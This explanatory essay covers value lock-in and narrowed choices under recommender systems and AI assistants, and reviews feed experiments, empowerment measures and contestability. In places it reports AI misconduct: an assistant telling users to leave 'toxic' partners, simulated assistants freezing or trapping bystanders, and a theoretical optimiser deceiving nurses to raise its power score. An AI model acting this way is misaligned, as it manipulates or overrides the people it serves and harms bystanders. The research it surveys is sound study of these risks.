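Nearly all the effects on their policy views were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions, both from the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 towards conservative positions on a scale from 0 to 1. People spent an average of only 23 minutes on the site, so the result can't rule out effects that take months to build up. It does count against the claim that a slanted list of recommendations quickly radicalises most viewers.

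Liu and colleagues also report that other researchers tested YouTube's recommender by giving automated accounts the viewing histories of real users, then switching the accounts from extreme to moderate videos. The recommendations soon stopped reflecting the extreme history. In the earlier case, by contrast, Bob recovers from his conspiracy beliefs and the recommender pushes him back toward them. A system that quickly follows people's changes of mind doesn't hold them to old preferences, though it may still reinforce their newest ones.

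Feelings towards political opponents seem somewhat easier to change than opinions on policy. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter). For a week, some users saw fewer posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and others saw more. Users then rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer of these posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs.

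The change in warmth showed up in a survey taken after the week ended, so it outlasted the moment of scrolling. Anger and sadness both moved by about four or five points out of 100 when people answered questions inside the feed, but the later survey showed no significant difference in either. In that survey, people reported how often they had felt these emotions during the week, not how strongly they felt them at the time, so it is a weak test of whether the emotions had faded. Nobody checked whether the extra warmth lasted a month.

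*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment that gives some evidence on whether such effects build up. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with either the normal feed or one of five alternatives. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, news from varied sources, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Taken together, they narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. They reduced a broader index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which is very small. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for opponents or support for political violence, and people who used them reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

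Months of treatment did not do much more than a week, though one might expect them to if small changes in a feed set off a strong self-reinforcing process. However, the two experiments changed feeds in different ways, and neither changed the feeds on people's phones. Stray and colleagues think they measured the level at which the effect settles, because users usually take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. They surveyed people while the alternative feeds were still running, so their results can't show whether the effect would have lasted once those feeds stopped.

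### Switching an algorithm on and off

The best evidence on lasting effects comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off.

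Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on these views. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

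Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because people keep following accounts they discovered through the algorithm. Among users who switched to it, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. The chronological feeds of those who had used the algorithm also had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of the other group. Someone who later turned the algorithm off would therefore still see much of what it had promoted. This could also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from replacing algorithmic feeds with chronological ones in 2020.

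This is a plausible way for an influence to continue after its source is gone, and the same could happen on the ward. If the hospital replaced the scheduler that had given Ben Tuesdays off, he might keep going to his Tuesday choir, and his requests would still reflect the old system.

But the experiment compared two groups who had chosen different feeds before the study began, rather than switching the algorithm on for one group, switching it off again and surveying them later. People who had picked the chronological feed were older and more educated, and adjusting for such differences didn't change the result. The groups may also have differed in ways nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see. The lasting effect on which accounts people follow is therefore well supported over seven weeks, but the lasting effect on opinions is an inference.

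### Small changes that a recommender picks up

Companies have run longer experiments on their own users, though these experiments mostly measure behaviour. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of industry experience, describes a YouTube experiment that made home page recommendations more varied. More users then watched at least one video a day, and the effect grew over more than four months. When the music service Pandora changed how many advertisements listeners heard, effects after a year could be more than double those after two months. Short experiments can therefore underestimate how far people will adapt to a system. Both experiments measured how much people used a service, which can change a great deal without any change in their values.

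*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment in which the recommender also adapted to the intervention. The intervention was a week-long campaign on a short-video platform that changed the ranking of at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user receives each day. Users' total time on the platform rose by about 2% that week and their use at night by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks.

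That comes closer to observing the whole loop than any of the political experiments. A tiny change in what people saw altered their behaviour, and a system that learns from behaviour then adjusted to it. So if a designer tries to correct a recommender by adding a few worthy items, the system may learn something unintended from people's reactions. But people can use an app late at night without valuing it, and many who do wish they didn't.

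### Asking an assistant who is right

Conversations with AI assistants bear more directly on values, because people ask assistants for moral judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The team used Claude models to rate the conversations, which let them avoid reading private messages.

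The researchers looked for conversations in which a person let the assistant make a value judgement for them instead of helping them make it. A moderate case might be someone who regularly asks the assistant whether they are a good person. A severe case might be someone who says they trust only the assistant's ethical guidance. Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At a hypothetical 100 million conversations a day, that would mean at least 10,000 severe cases daily.

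The researchers examined 7,883 moderate or severe cases more closely. People most often asked for verdicts on others in their lives, their own behaviour, or whether a relationship could work. In one group of conversations, the assistant confidently called people's partners "toxic" or "manipulative" and told them to leave. Users rarely pushed back. These conversations mostly stayed at the same level as people returned for one verdict after another, whereas conversations about conspiracies tended to escalate.

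None of this shows that anyone's values changed. Sharma and colleagues measured what they call the "potential" for distortion, and in the December conversations they found no case in which a person had demonstrably made a value judgement that wasn't their own. Their method was unlikely to find many such cases because it examined each conversation separately, so it would miss people who later regretted a decision but never told the assistant. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

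A nurse who asks an AI assistant whether it is selfish to refuse night shifts may want a second opinion, as she might from a friend. But the same assistant answers very many nurses. If it favored the same answer each time, it could shift a whole profession's idea of what is selfish, even though each conversation looked harmless. The study didn't test for this effect, but it would be worth testing.

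It did examine whether users' approval could train assistants to make more judgements for them. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Conversations where people had actually acted or judged against their own values received a lower share, partly because these often contained expressions of regret. Training directly on thumbs-up would therefore give an assistant some reward for making people's judgements for them, as long as they didn't come to regret it within the same conversation.

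Developers often train a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer, and use its scores to guide the assistant rather than relying on raw ratings alone. To test one, the researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 conversations that might tempt an assistant into disempowering answers, such as making a decision for the user. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such answers, generated 32 new answers to each, and checked which ones the preference model favoured. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, so on these artificial prompts, at least, the preference model neither amplified nor corrected the problem.

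The share of user-rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025 but stayed below 10%. A loop in which assistants learned from approving users would produce such a rise, but so would a change in who leaves ratings or a growing willingness to discuss personal problems with an assistant. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

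### Which links researchers have measured

| Link in the loop | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| A system changes what people see and do | Measured in randomised experiments, sometimes with large effects |
| It changes their opinions or feelings | Measured, with small effects on some outcomes and none on many others |
| The change in opinions lasts after the system stops | Inferred from a comparison of two groups on X |
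| The system learns from the changed behaviour | Measured on a short-video platform; for language models, only suggested by the timing of version changes |
| Repeated rounds narrow what people value | Not measured; opinions converged in a simulation, and the mathematical result covers only beliefs about a fact |

The experiments on feeds also measured things that change more easily than values do. Someone can feel two degrees warmer towards the other party, or rank immigration higher among the country's problems, without changing their values. To test for value lock-in, researchers would have to follow the same people for years, switch the system off for some of them, and compare versions of the system trained with and without their data. Companies that run feeds and assistants could do this far more easily than outsiders, since they control the system and its training.

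## How a design can narrow choices without changing preferences

When a ward manager stops two nurses from trading shifts, the nurses' preferences stay the same, but their option set shrinks. A person's option set is the courses of action they can actually take at a given time. A system can shrink it by removing an option or by making one too difficult or expensive for most people to use.

The ward's score doesn't count a nurse's ability to change her plans. Once the optimiser has found the best rota, no swap can raise the score and some will lower it. Allowing swaps can therefore only hurt a manager who is judged on the score. To protect people's options, a designer would have to include them in the objective or the constraints, which requires a way to measure them.

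### Counting options

*On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) starts from three axioms. All sets with a single option rank equally, because they offer no choice. Two options offer more freedom than either one alone. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which ranks higher.

These axioms allow only one ranking, which measures freedom by the number of options. Take four schedules, a, b, c and d. The sets {a} and {b} tie, so adding c to both gives a tie between {a, c} and {b, c}. The sets {c} and {d} also tie, so adding b to both gives a tie between {b, c} and {b, d}. By steps like these, every pair ties with every other pair. Since {a, b} ranks above {b}, adding c to both means that {a, b, c} ranks above {b, c}. In general, sets of the same size tie, and a larger set ranks above a smaller one.

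Pattanaik and Xu considered it naive to measure freedom by the number of options. Van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options*, repeats their counterexample, in which a traveller who can take a train or a red car has, by this measure, no more freedom than one who can take a blue car or a red car. By the same measure, a nurse would have more freedom with ten start times five minutes apart than with a choice between days and nights.

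One fix, proposed by Amartya Sen, is to take account of what people prefer. That would be risky on the ward because Ben has stopped asking for Sundays. A measure based on his present preferences might show little loss when the hospital withdraws that option. Van Hees thinks preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it they have.

The other repair is to give more credit for options that differ more, which is surprisingly hard. Suppose shifts can start at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 or 18:00, and the distance between a new start time and a set is the gap between that time and the nearest one already in the set. Van Hees replaces the third axiom with a weaker one. If two sets offer equal freedom, adding the same option to both adds more freedom to the set it is further from. If one set already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option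 is at least as far from it as from the other set.

The sets {6} and {18} tie. Adding 14 to both ranks {6, 14} above {14, 18}, because 14 is further from 6 than from 18. Adding 10 to both then leaves the ranking unchanged, because 10 is four hours from the nearest time in each, so {6, 10, 14} ranks above {10, 14, 18}. Adding the same two times in the opposite order gives the opposite result, which is a contradiction. Adding 10 first ranks {10, 18} above {6, 10}, and adding 14 then leaves {10, 14, 18} above {6, 10, 14}.

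Measuring distance to the furthest option leads to a similar contradiction. These proofs mean that a hospital can't expect a few obvious principles to settle how much freedom a rota offers. They don't rule out every measure of diversity, though, and van Hees points to other approaches that avoid the problem.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists have developed a different measure, called empowerment, of how much a person's actions can affect what happens to them. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes it as quantifying the options "available and visible" to an organism. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) motivates the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which most people would prefer to own even when they have no bottle to open.

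Let A be a person's action and S what they later observe. Empowerment is

𝔈 = max I(A; S), with I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about what will happen, measured in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. The difference is the information that the action carries about what will happen. Empowerment is the maximum of this difference over all the ways the person could choose their actions, so it measures the influence they could have, whether or not they use it.

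If the person's choices fully determine the result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the person can bring about. A nurse who can get any of eight schedules by asking for it has log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If a new scheduler leaves her only two, she has 1 bit.

Empowerment improves on counting options when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the hospital keeps all eight schedules but assigns one by lottery, whatever the nurse asks for. She could still get any of them, but her empowerment is zero. If she can ask for one of two schedules and gets the one she asked for 90% of the time, her empowerment is about 0.53 bits.

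However, empowerment does not distinguish trivial results from important ones. Choosing among thirty break times gives a nurse 4.9 bits of empowerment, while choosing between day and night shifts gives her only 1. Raz's man in the pit has plenty of trivial choices, but he is not autonomous.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) constructs a case in which an assistant that maximises empowerment leaves a person unable to reach any of their goals. The person has three steps in which to reach one of four goals. The assistant can either let them move towards the goals or block the goals and give them a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so the board gives 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals open, the person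 can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible results, or 3.7 bits. The assistant therefore blocks the goals and provides the switches.

Defenders of empowerment could reply that nobody knows in advance what people will want, so general influence is the best thing to preserve. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives this reply some mathematical support. It proves that, in worlds with a finite number of states, high empowerment guarantees a certain ability to adapt to a task revealed later, provided that all kinds of tasks are equally likely. If some kinds are more likely than others, a highly empowered state may not help at all. Nurses' wishes about rotas are uneven in this way, since far more nurses want Christmas off than a particular Tuesday in March.

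### Measuring what people can achieve

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, bring goals back in without asking which goal a person has. For each goal g that someone might have, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, with a discount for delay. A person's power is then

I = log₂ [C(g₁)^ζ + C(g₂)^ζ + …],

where ζ is a number above 1 that gives extra weight to reliable options. They suggest ζ = 2. A nurse who can be sure of any of four schedules has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she would get each of them only half the time, she has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. The useless switches add nothing to her power, unless someone lists them among the goals, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of influence over the result.

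C(g) is hard to estimate, because it concerns what would happen if people pursued goals they may not have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a check that needs only records of real requests. It compares P, how often people get what they pursue, with Q, how often they would get it by chance:

d(P, Q) = P log₂ (P / Q) + (1 − P) log₂ [(1 − P) / (1 − Q)].

The result is a lower limit on how much the outcomes reveal about what people were trying to get. Suppose each nurse gets two days off a week and wants one particular day off, with all seven equally likely. By chance, she would get that day 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. If nurses get the day they ask for 29% of the time, the result is 0 bits and asking seems pointless. If they get it 90% of the time, the result is about 1.2 bits.

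A scheduler that always refused the requested day would also score about 0.5 bits, because a consistent refusal reveals what the nurse asked for. The hospital would therefore have to check that P is above Q. It would also have to remember Ben, who no longer makes requests and so doesn't appear in the records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the check to monitor a system, not to train it.

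### One person's loss in a rising total

Suppose a new scheduler gives four of Ana's colleagues more choice and leaves her with none. The last column uses a formula by Heitzig and Potham that gives more weight to people with little power.

| | Ana | Each of four colleagues | Total bits | Weighted measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old scheduler | 4 schedules, 2 bits | 4 schedules, 2 bits | 10 | −0.32 |
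| New scheduler | 1 schedule, 0 bits | 8 schedules, 3 bits | 12 | −0.58 |

The total rises by two bits although Ana has lost every choice she had. The weighted measure falls. Its formula is

P = −log₂ [2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …],

where I₁, I₂ and so on are the individuals' power and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, and schedules that nurses can be sure of getting, each nurse contributes 1 divided by the number of schedules open to her. Going from four schedules to one adds 0.75 to the sum in brackets, while going from four to eight subtracts only 0.125.

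Heitzig and Potham prove that when k ≤ 2^ξ − 1, no gain to k other people who also start with one bit can make up for taking away someone's last bit. With ξ = 1, this protects a nurse against the gains of only one colleague. Protecting her against the gains of all 23 colleagues on a ward of 24 would take a ξ of about 4.6. The designer still has to choose ξ, much as the ward manager chose 0.8 and 0.2, and a high value would forbid some changes that nearly everyone wants.

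The loss can also fall on someone the system was never meant to serve. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues simulated an assistant that helps one user on a small grid with walls and boxes, while a bystander pursues their own goals. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant left them with less empowerment than one acting at random. They trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it, and tested each ability in 100 random layouts.

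| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: user's empowerment maximised | Bystander disempowered: user's goal inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Any fall, however small, counts under this definition, so the percentages don't show how much bystanders lost. Some of the behaviour was severe, though. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when the user was near. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't benefit the user.

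Maximising the user's empowerment was much safer for the bystander when the assistant could freeze people. Yang and colleagues think this is because their calculation of the user's empowerment assumed that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant had less to gain from stopping them. The greater safety was probably not due to the objective giving the bystander any weight.

Among 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective significantly raised that empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. On a ward, one nurse's personal assistant could similarly disempower her colleagues by claiming the best shifts as soon as they appeared. Her colleagues would lose options to a program that had no information about what they wanted.

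### An assistant that stops at decisions

Researchers have also trained language models to leave choices to people. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) worked on assistants that suggest the next piece of a computer program. Such assistants often write a long block containing a mistake that the programmer then has to find and fix. The researchers wanted the assistant to write the obvious parts and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

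The method needs only existing programs as data. It cuts a program off at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the following text is. It then trains the assistant on the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, on the assumption that a decision begins where the text becomes hard to predict.

When a language model played the programmer, this training raised the success rate on difficult problems by an average of 192% over ordinary fine-tuning. In a test with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the new assistant than an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Participants accepted 8.1% of the new assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people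 may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less. The models were small by current standards, and the tasks were programming puzzles.

The method treats predictable choices as ones that people don't need to make. This is reasonable for routine code but less reasonable for decisions about how to live. A scheduling assistant trained this way could fill in Ben's Sundays as working days because he has always worked them, making that choice for him when he might want to reconsider it.

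### When more options are worse

An assistant that maximises empowerment has no reason to stop adding options, but people make more mistakes with long menus. Heitzig and Potham work out the best length for someone who usually, but not always, picks what they want. If the person is m times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, their measure of power is highest with about

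k = (m − 1) / (ζ − 1)

options. With m = 20 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 schedules.

This answer is better than "as many as possible", but it still allows too many schedules. A nurse choosing from 19 schedules would pick the one she wanted with probability 20/38, or about 53%. With eight schedules she would pick it 74% of the time, and many nurses would probably prefer that. Raising ζ to 3 shortens the best menu to nine or ten. So even the claim that a menu is too long depends on the value of ζ, which somebody has to choose.

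Their work is theoretical, and they predict some unwelcome behaviour. An AI that maximised their measure might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to coordinate. On the ward, it could falsely tell each nurse that all the others had agreed to work one weekend in four, so that they all did and could plan around it. This would increase the nurses' power as the formula measures it, but it would violate the independence from manipulation that autonomy requires.

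### Choosing a school in San Francisco

A growing number of American school districts use matching algorithms to assign children to public schools based on families' rankings of the schools. According to *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021) by Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, the designers hoped to promote transparency, equity and community. But San Francisco's school district voted to stop using its algorithm and redesign it completely, because it wasn't promoting educational equity in practice.

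Robertson and colleagues argue that the design assumed ideal participation and overlooked the barriers that many families face, particularly because of socioeconomic inequality. Matching theory assumes that families know their preferences and submit them. In practice, a parent has to find out about the schools, fill in the ranking on time and get the child to school every morning. If we count only the schools on the form, two families who can rank the same 20 schools have equal options, even if one has no car and can reach only three of them by bus.

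A family that can't reach a school will probably leave it off its list, and the matching algorithm can't distinguish that from not wanting the school. If the family then gets the first of the three schools it listed, the match looks like a success.

A bus route might have made the distant schools reachable, but better mathematics would not have. Robertson and colleagues recommend direct and continuing engagement with the people affected, and warn against expecting an algorithm alone to solve a social and political problem. The case also shows that lock-in isn't inevitable, since a public body with the authority to replace the system did so.

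### Options that remain but cost too much

Many companies use algorithmic management, in which software does part of a manager's job, such as assigning shifts or deliveries, setting pay and rating workers. Some of these systems track a worker's acceptance rate, the share of offered jobs that they take.

Suppose a nursing agency's app is designed to fill shifts quickly, and lets nurses who accept at least 90% of their offers see new shifts an hour before everyone else. A nurse who gets 20 offers a month can accept or refuse each one, which gives her 20 bits of empowerment. But if she needs the early access to earn a living, she can refuse at most two offers. That leaves 211 patterns of answers, or fewer than 8 bits. The standard formula would still give 20, because it includes the patterns that would lose her the income she needs. The doctors who risk their licences if they prescribe more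 than NarxCare advises are in a similar position.

Workers often adapt such systems beyond what the designers intended, and Herrmann treats that flexibility as necessary for a system to keep developing. For example, nurses on one ward can agree among themselves who will take a shift and then accept it in the app. This restores some of their options, but agency nurses who have never met can't do the same. The workaround can also conceal the problem, because the agency sees only a high acceptance rate.

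Herrmann also holds that workers need to see what they could do next, not only what they have done. An app that shows each nurse one shift at a time, with a minute to answer, fails this requirement because she can't compare that shift with the others she might get. This is true even if she is free to refuse every offer.

### When a restriction adds to freedom

Every rule removes some options, so a critic could say that complaints about narrowed choices apply to any organised activity. Requiring drivers to keep to one side of the road lets them travel to many more places. If nurses on a ward could change their shifts at any hour, no one could rely on the rota.

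Heitzig and Potham reach a similar conclusion about AI systems. In their model, an AI that can commit in advance to how it will respond will usually do so, because people who know its response can plan accordingly. They also expect it to follow social norms that help most people reach their goals, though they don't prove this. Neither behavior counts toward empowerment as usually defined, because that measure doesn't depend on what people expect.

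Their measure of power can show when a restriction is worth having. Suppose a nurse can request any of eight schedules, but late changes mean that each request succeeds only half the time. With ζ = 2, she has log₂ (8 × 0.5²) = 1 bit of power. If the ward then bans late changes and offers only four schedules, all guaranteed, she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The rule halves the number of schedules but increases her power, because she can count on getting the one she chooses and plan around it.

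A restriction therefore increases freedom overall if the options it adds or makes more reliable outweigh those it removes. It should also be no tighter than the benefit requires. A ban on swaps in the last 24 hours before a shift might meet both conditions, because colleagues and patients depend on knowing who will turn up. The manager's ban on every swap does not, because it protects a fraction of a point on the score, and a swap between two equally qualified nurses leaves the ward just as well staffed.

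The benefits also have to reach the people whose choices are restricted. If all four guaranteed schedules include nights, the formula still gives Ana 2 bits, because it weights every schedule equally. She would have been better off with the old rota and an even chance of working days. Before choosing which four schedules to keep, the ward would have to ask the nurses which ones they need most.

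## Giving participants the means to contest decisions and objectives

A hospital can ask its nurses which schedules they most value and still produce a rota that harms some of them. Those nurses then need contestability, which means that the people a system affects can challenge it with a real chance of changing something.

### Explanation, consent, appeal and exit

An explanation gives people information they may need to challenge a decision. But if the manager showed Ana that the program put her on nights because of her January request, she would still be on nights. Hirsbrunner and Kleemann (2025) argue in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that contestability goes far beyond explanation. People also need a channel for asking someone to intervene, admit a mistake and perhaps correct it.

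People usually consent to a system before they know how it will affect them. For example, a worker might agree in January to work night shifts, then have a baby in April. Even if everyone consents at the start, the system may give them no way to withdraw that consent later.

An appeal is one kind of challenge, a request to reconsider a particular decision, usually under the existing rules. Exit means leaving the system. Dobbe and colleagues want designers to ask whether people can leave without risk and have somewhere else to go, and whether they can make proposals that someone will seriously consider. Ana could leave only by giving up her job, and her colleagues would still have the same rota. The possibility of exit can strengthen a challenge, though, because a manager who is short of nurses has more reason to listen to those who might resign.

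Hirsbrunner and Kleemann treat contesting as a social practice that people have to know how to carry out. They need some idea of how the system works and a shared sense of what counts as a legitimate complaint. A nurse who has never seen anyone challenge a rota may lack both, even if the hospital has a form for doing so.

### A decision, its rule and its objective

Ana can challenge a single decision by asking the manager to take her off nights in July. She can also challenge the rule that January requests count all year, or the objective, 0.8 × coverage + 0.2 × preferences, which determines how much weight anyone's request gets.

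Suppose the manager grants her appeal and gives her July nights to a colleague. In August the optimiser reads the same January file and puts her on nights again. She has to appeal every month, and so does any colleague whose life has changed.

Suppose the hospital then lets nurses update their requests monthly. This solves most of Ana's problem but may do little for Ben, even if he starts asking for Sundays again. If the month's rota has 300 shifts and the nurses make 120 requests, an empty shift lowers the score by 0.8/300, or about 0.0027, and a refused request lowers it by 0.2/120, or about 0.0017. If giving Ben a Sunday off would leave one shift empty, the optimiser will therefore refuse his request, however recent it is. With weights of 0.7 for filled shifts and 0.3 for requests, the empty shift would lower the score by about 0.0023 and the refusal by 0.0025, so the optimiser would grant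 his request.

The hospital may have good reasons to put filling a shift ahead of giving someone Sunday off. But Ben can't question that priority by appealing against his rota, because the rota applies it correctly.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that an agency can keep using a rule for years after people successfully appeal against it. From 2016 the welfare agency sent automated debt notices, many of them calculated by assuming that a person had earned their yearly income evenly over the year. People whose earnings varied received demands for money they didn't owe. In 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that this method could not lawfully establish a debt. The agency did not appeal, but it kept using the method on other people until late 2019, when it faced a case in the Federal Court.

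### Designing systems that people can challenge

Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, build on their own earlier framework for "contestable AI by design". The framework covers the whole life of a system, because by the time somebody can appeal against a decision, designers have already made most of the choices behind it. It recommends five features:

| Feature | What it could mean on the ward |
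|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour | The program cannot give a nurse two shifts less than eleven hours apart |
| Interactive control over automated decisions | Nurses and the manager can correct a draft before it takes effect |
| Explanations of the system's behaviour | Each nurse can see which requests and rules produced her shifts |
| Requests for human review and intervention | A nurse can put her case to someone with the authority to change the rota |
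| Tools for scrutiny | Staff and their union can inspect the weights and the results for the whole ward |

The framework also recommends six practices for developers. They should set limits on the system before building it, check its quality during development, keep checking it once it is in use, reduce risks in its surroundings (for example, by training its users), and accept oversight by outside bodies. The sixth practice is an "agonistic" approach to development, in which people with opposing views dispute how the system should represent them. The word comes from agonistic pluralism, a political theory that regards continuing conflict between opponents as a normal part of democracy.

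In the later work, Alfrink and colleagues describe how government policy becomes software and software produces decisions. They add five feedback loops for objections. Three let citizens appeal against decisions, take part in developing the software, and take part in making the policy. The other two inform the developers and the policymakers of patterns across all the appeals.

These loops roughly match challenges to a decision, a rule and an objective, but it can be hard to tell which loop an objective belongs to. At the Suita water office, the developers set the thirteen weights by trial and consultation while building the program, so a citizen who took part only in making policy might never have come across them.

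In the monitoring design, an archive stores every objection and a program searches it for patterns. If a pattern meets certain conditions, the program alerts a human reviewer, who decides what to do. Nine appeals in one month against shifts based on outdated requests would point clearly to the January rule. The archive would miss Ben, though, so the hospital would also need to check how the rota treats nurses who never complain.

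Alfrink and colleagues tested an infographic of these ideas in five workshops with 18 professional designers in the Netherlands. They asked the designers to make an Amsterdam system for detecting illegal holiday rentals easier to contest. The designers sketched for 33 to 55 minutes in each workshop and produced ten concepts in total. The test suggests that practitioners can work with the framework, but nobody built the concepts or tried them with people the city might investigate.

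Developers may not think of contestability without such prompting. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at Australia's national science agency about eight ethical principles. Contestability came up in eight interviews, compared with 19 for reliability and safety. Some of the difference probably reflects the agency's work, since a model of crops or genomes makes no decisions about individuals. The government principle that guided the interviews covered only challenges to a system's "use or output", so a developer could satisfy it without letting anyone question the objective.

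### Values on a par

Dobbe and colleagues argue that designers can't settle some choices about objectives by learning what people prefer, because the values at stake are "on a par", an idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two options are on a par if people can compare them and both matter to a similar degree, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

Two options aren't necessarily equal just because neither is better. Philosophers test whether they are equal by slightly improving one. Suppose a nurse is choosing between a fixed weekly pattern and the freedom to pick her shifts each month, and neither seems better to her. If the two were equal, an extra £5 a month for the fixed pattern should decide the matter. If she is still torn after the offer, they were not equal.

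In Chang's view, people can resolve such a choice by committing to one option, which gives them a new reason for it. The nurse might decide to be someone with a settled routine and arrange her life around the fixed pattern. A program that analysed her behaviour a year later would detect a preference for that pattern. But she did not have that preference when the designer had to choose, so more data could not have revealed it.

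Dobbe and colleagues extend Chang's idea from individuals to groups, whose members have different interests and unequal power. One nurse's commitment to a routine gives her colleagues no reason to adopt it, and a designer who commits on everyone's behalf imposes a choice on them. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want organised dissent throughout development. They follow the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that dissent both restrains a majority and keeps the group's decisions experimental, so that people can test and amend a policy.

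Dobbe and colleagues look for such choices at four stages. When a team defines the problem, it has to include enough people for its decision to be legitimate, but not so many that it can't reach one. When it builds the model, it has to choose what to leave out, and some people may want to argue about what it omits. During testing, it has to check that the system meets its specification and that it works acceptably in its real setting. Once the system is in use, people need ways to object and to leave. If dissent persists, Dobbe and colleagues would keep open the option of not building the system.

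One example is a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos. It produced false matches, 40% of which involved people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommended for such a sensitive task. Further tests could measure the errors at each threshold, but they could not settle whether a safe product only has to work well at the recommended setting or must also protect the public when a police force ignores the recommendation.

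### Would an uncertain optimiser be enough?

A defender of preference learning could answer that a well-designed system never assumes its objective is right. In the approach associated with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns from their behaviour. Such a system would have a reason to ask before acting and could treat a nurse's objection as evidence.

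The ward's two rotas provide a test: A fills 98% of shifts and meets 50% of requests, and B 95% and 70%. If w is the weight on coverage, A scores higher when

0.98w + 0.50(1 − w) > 0.95w + 0.70(1 − w),

which is true when w is above about 0.87. Suppose the optimiser gives equal probability to weights of 0.8 and 0.9. The expected scores are 0.908 for A and 0.9125 for B, so it produces B.

Suppose the optimiser surveys the nurses, and half favour each weight. A larger survey would only confirm more strongly that opinion is evenly divided, and the optimiser would still produce B. It would have settled the dispute by averaging, a method nobody on the ward agreed to.

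A more careful design would keep both weights and act alone only if the same rota were best under each. Otherwise, it would leave the choice to people. This would be an improvement because it would show people hard choices that a calculation would otherwise hide. But the nurses would then need a fair procedure for choosing between A and B, as Dobbe and colleagues recommend.

The optimiser's uncertainty also covers only the aims its designer listed. If an aim is missing from the list, someone has to object to the list itself.

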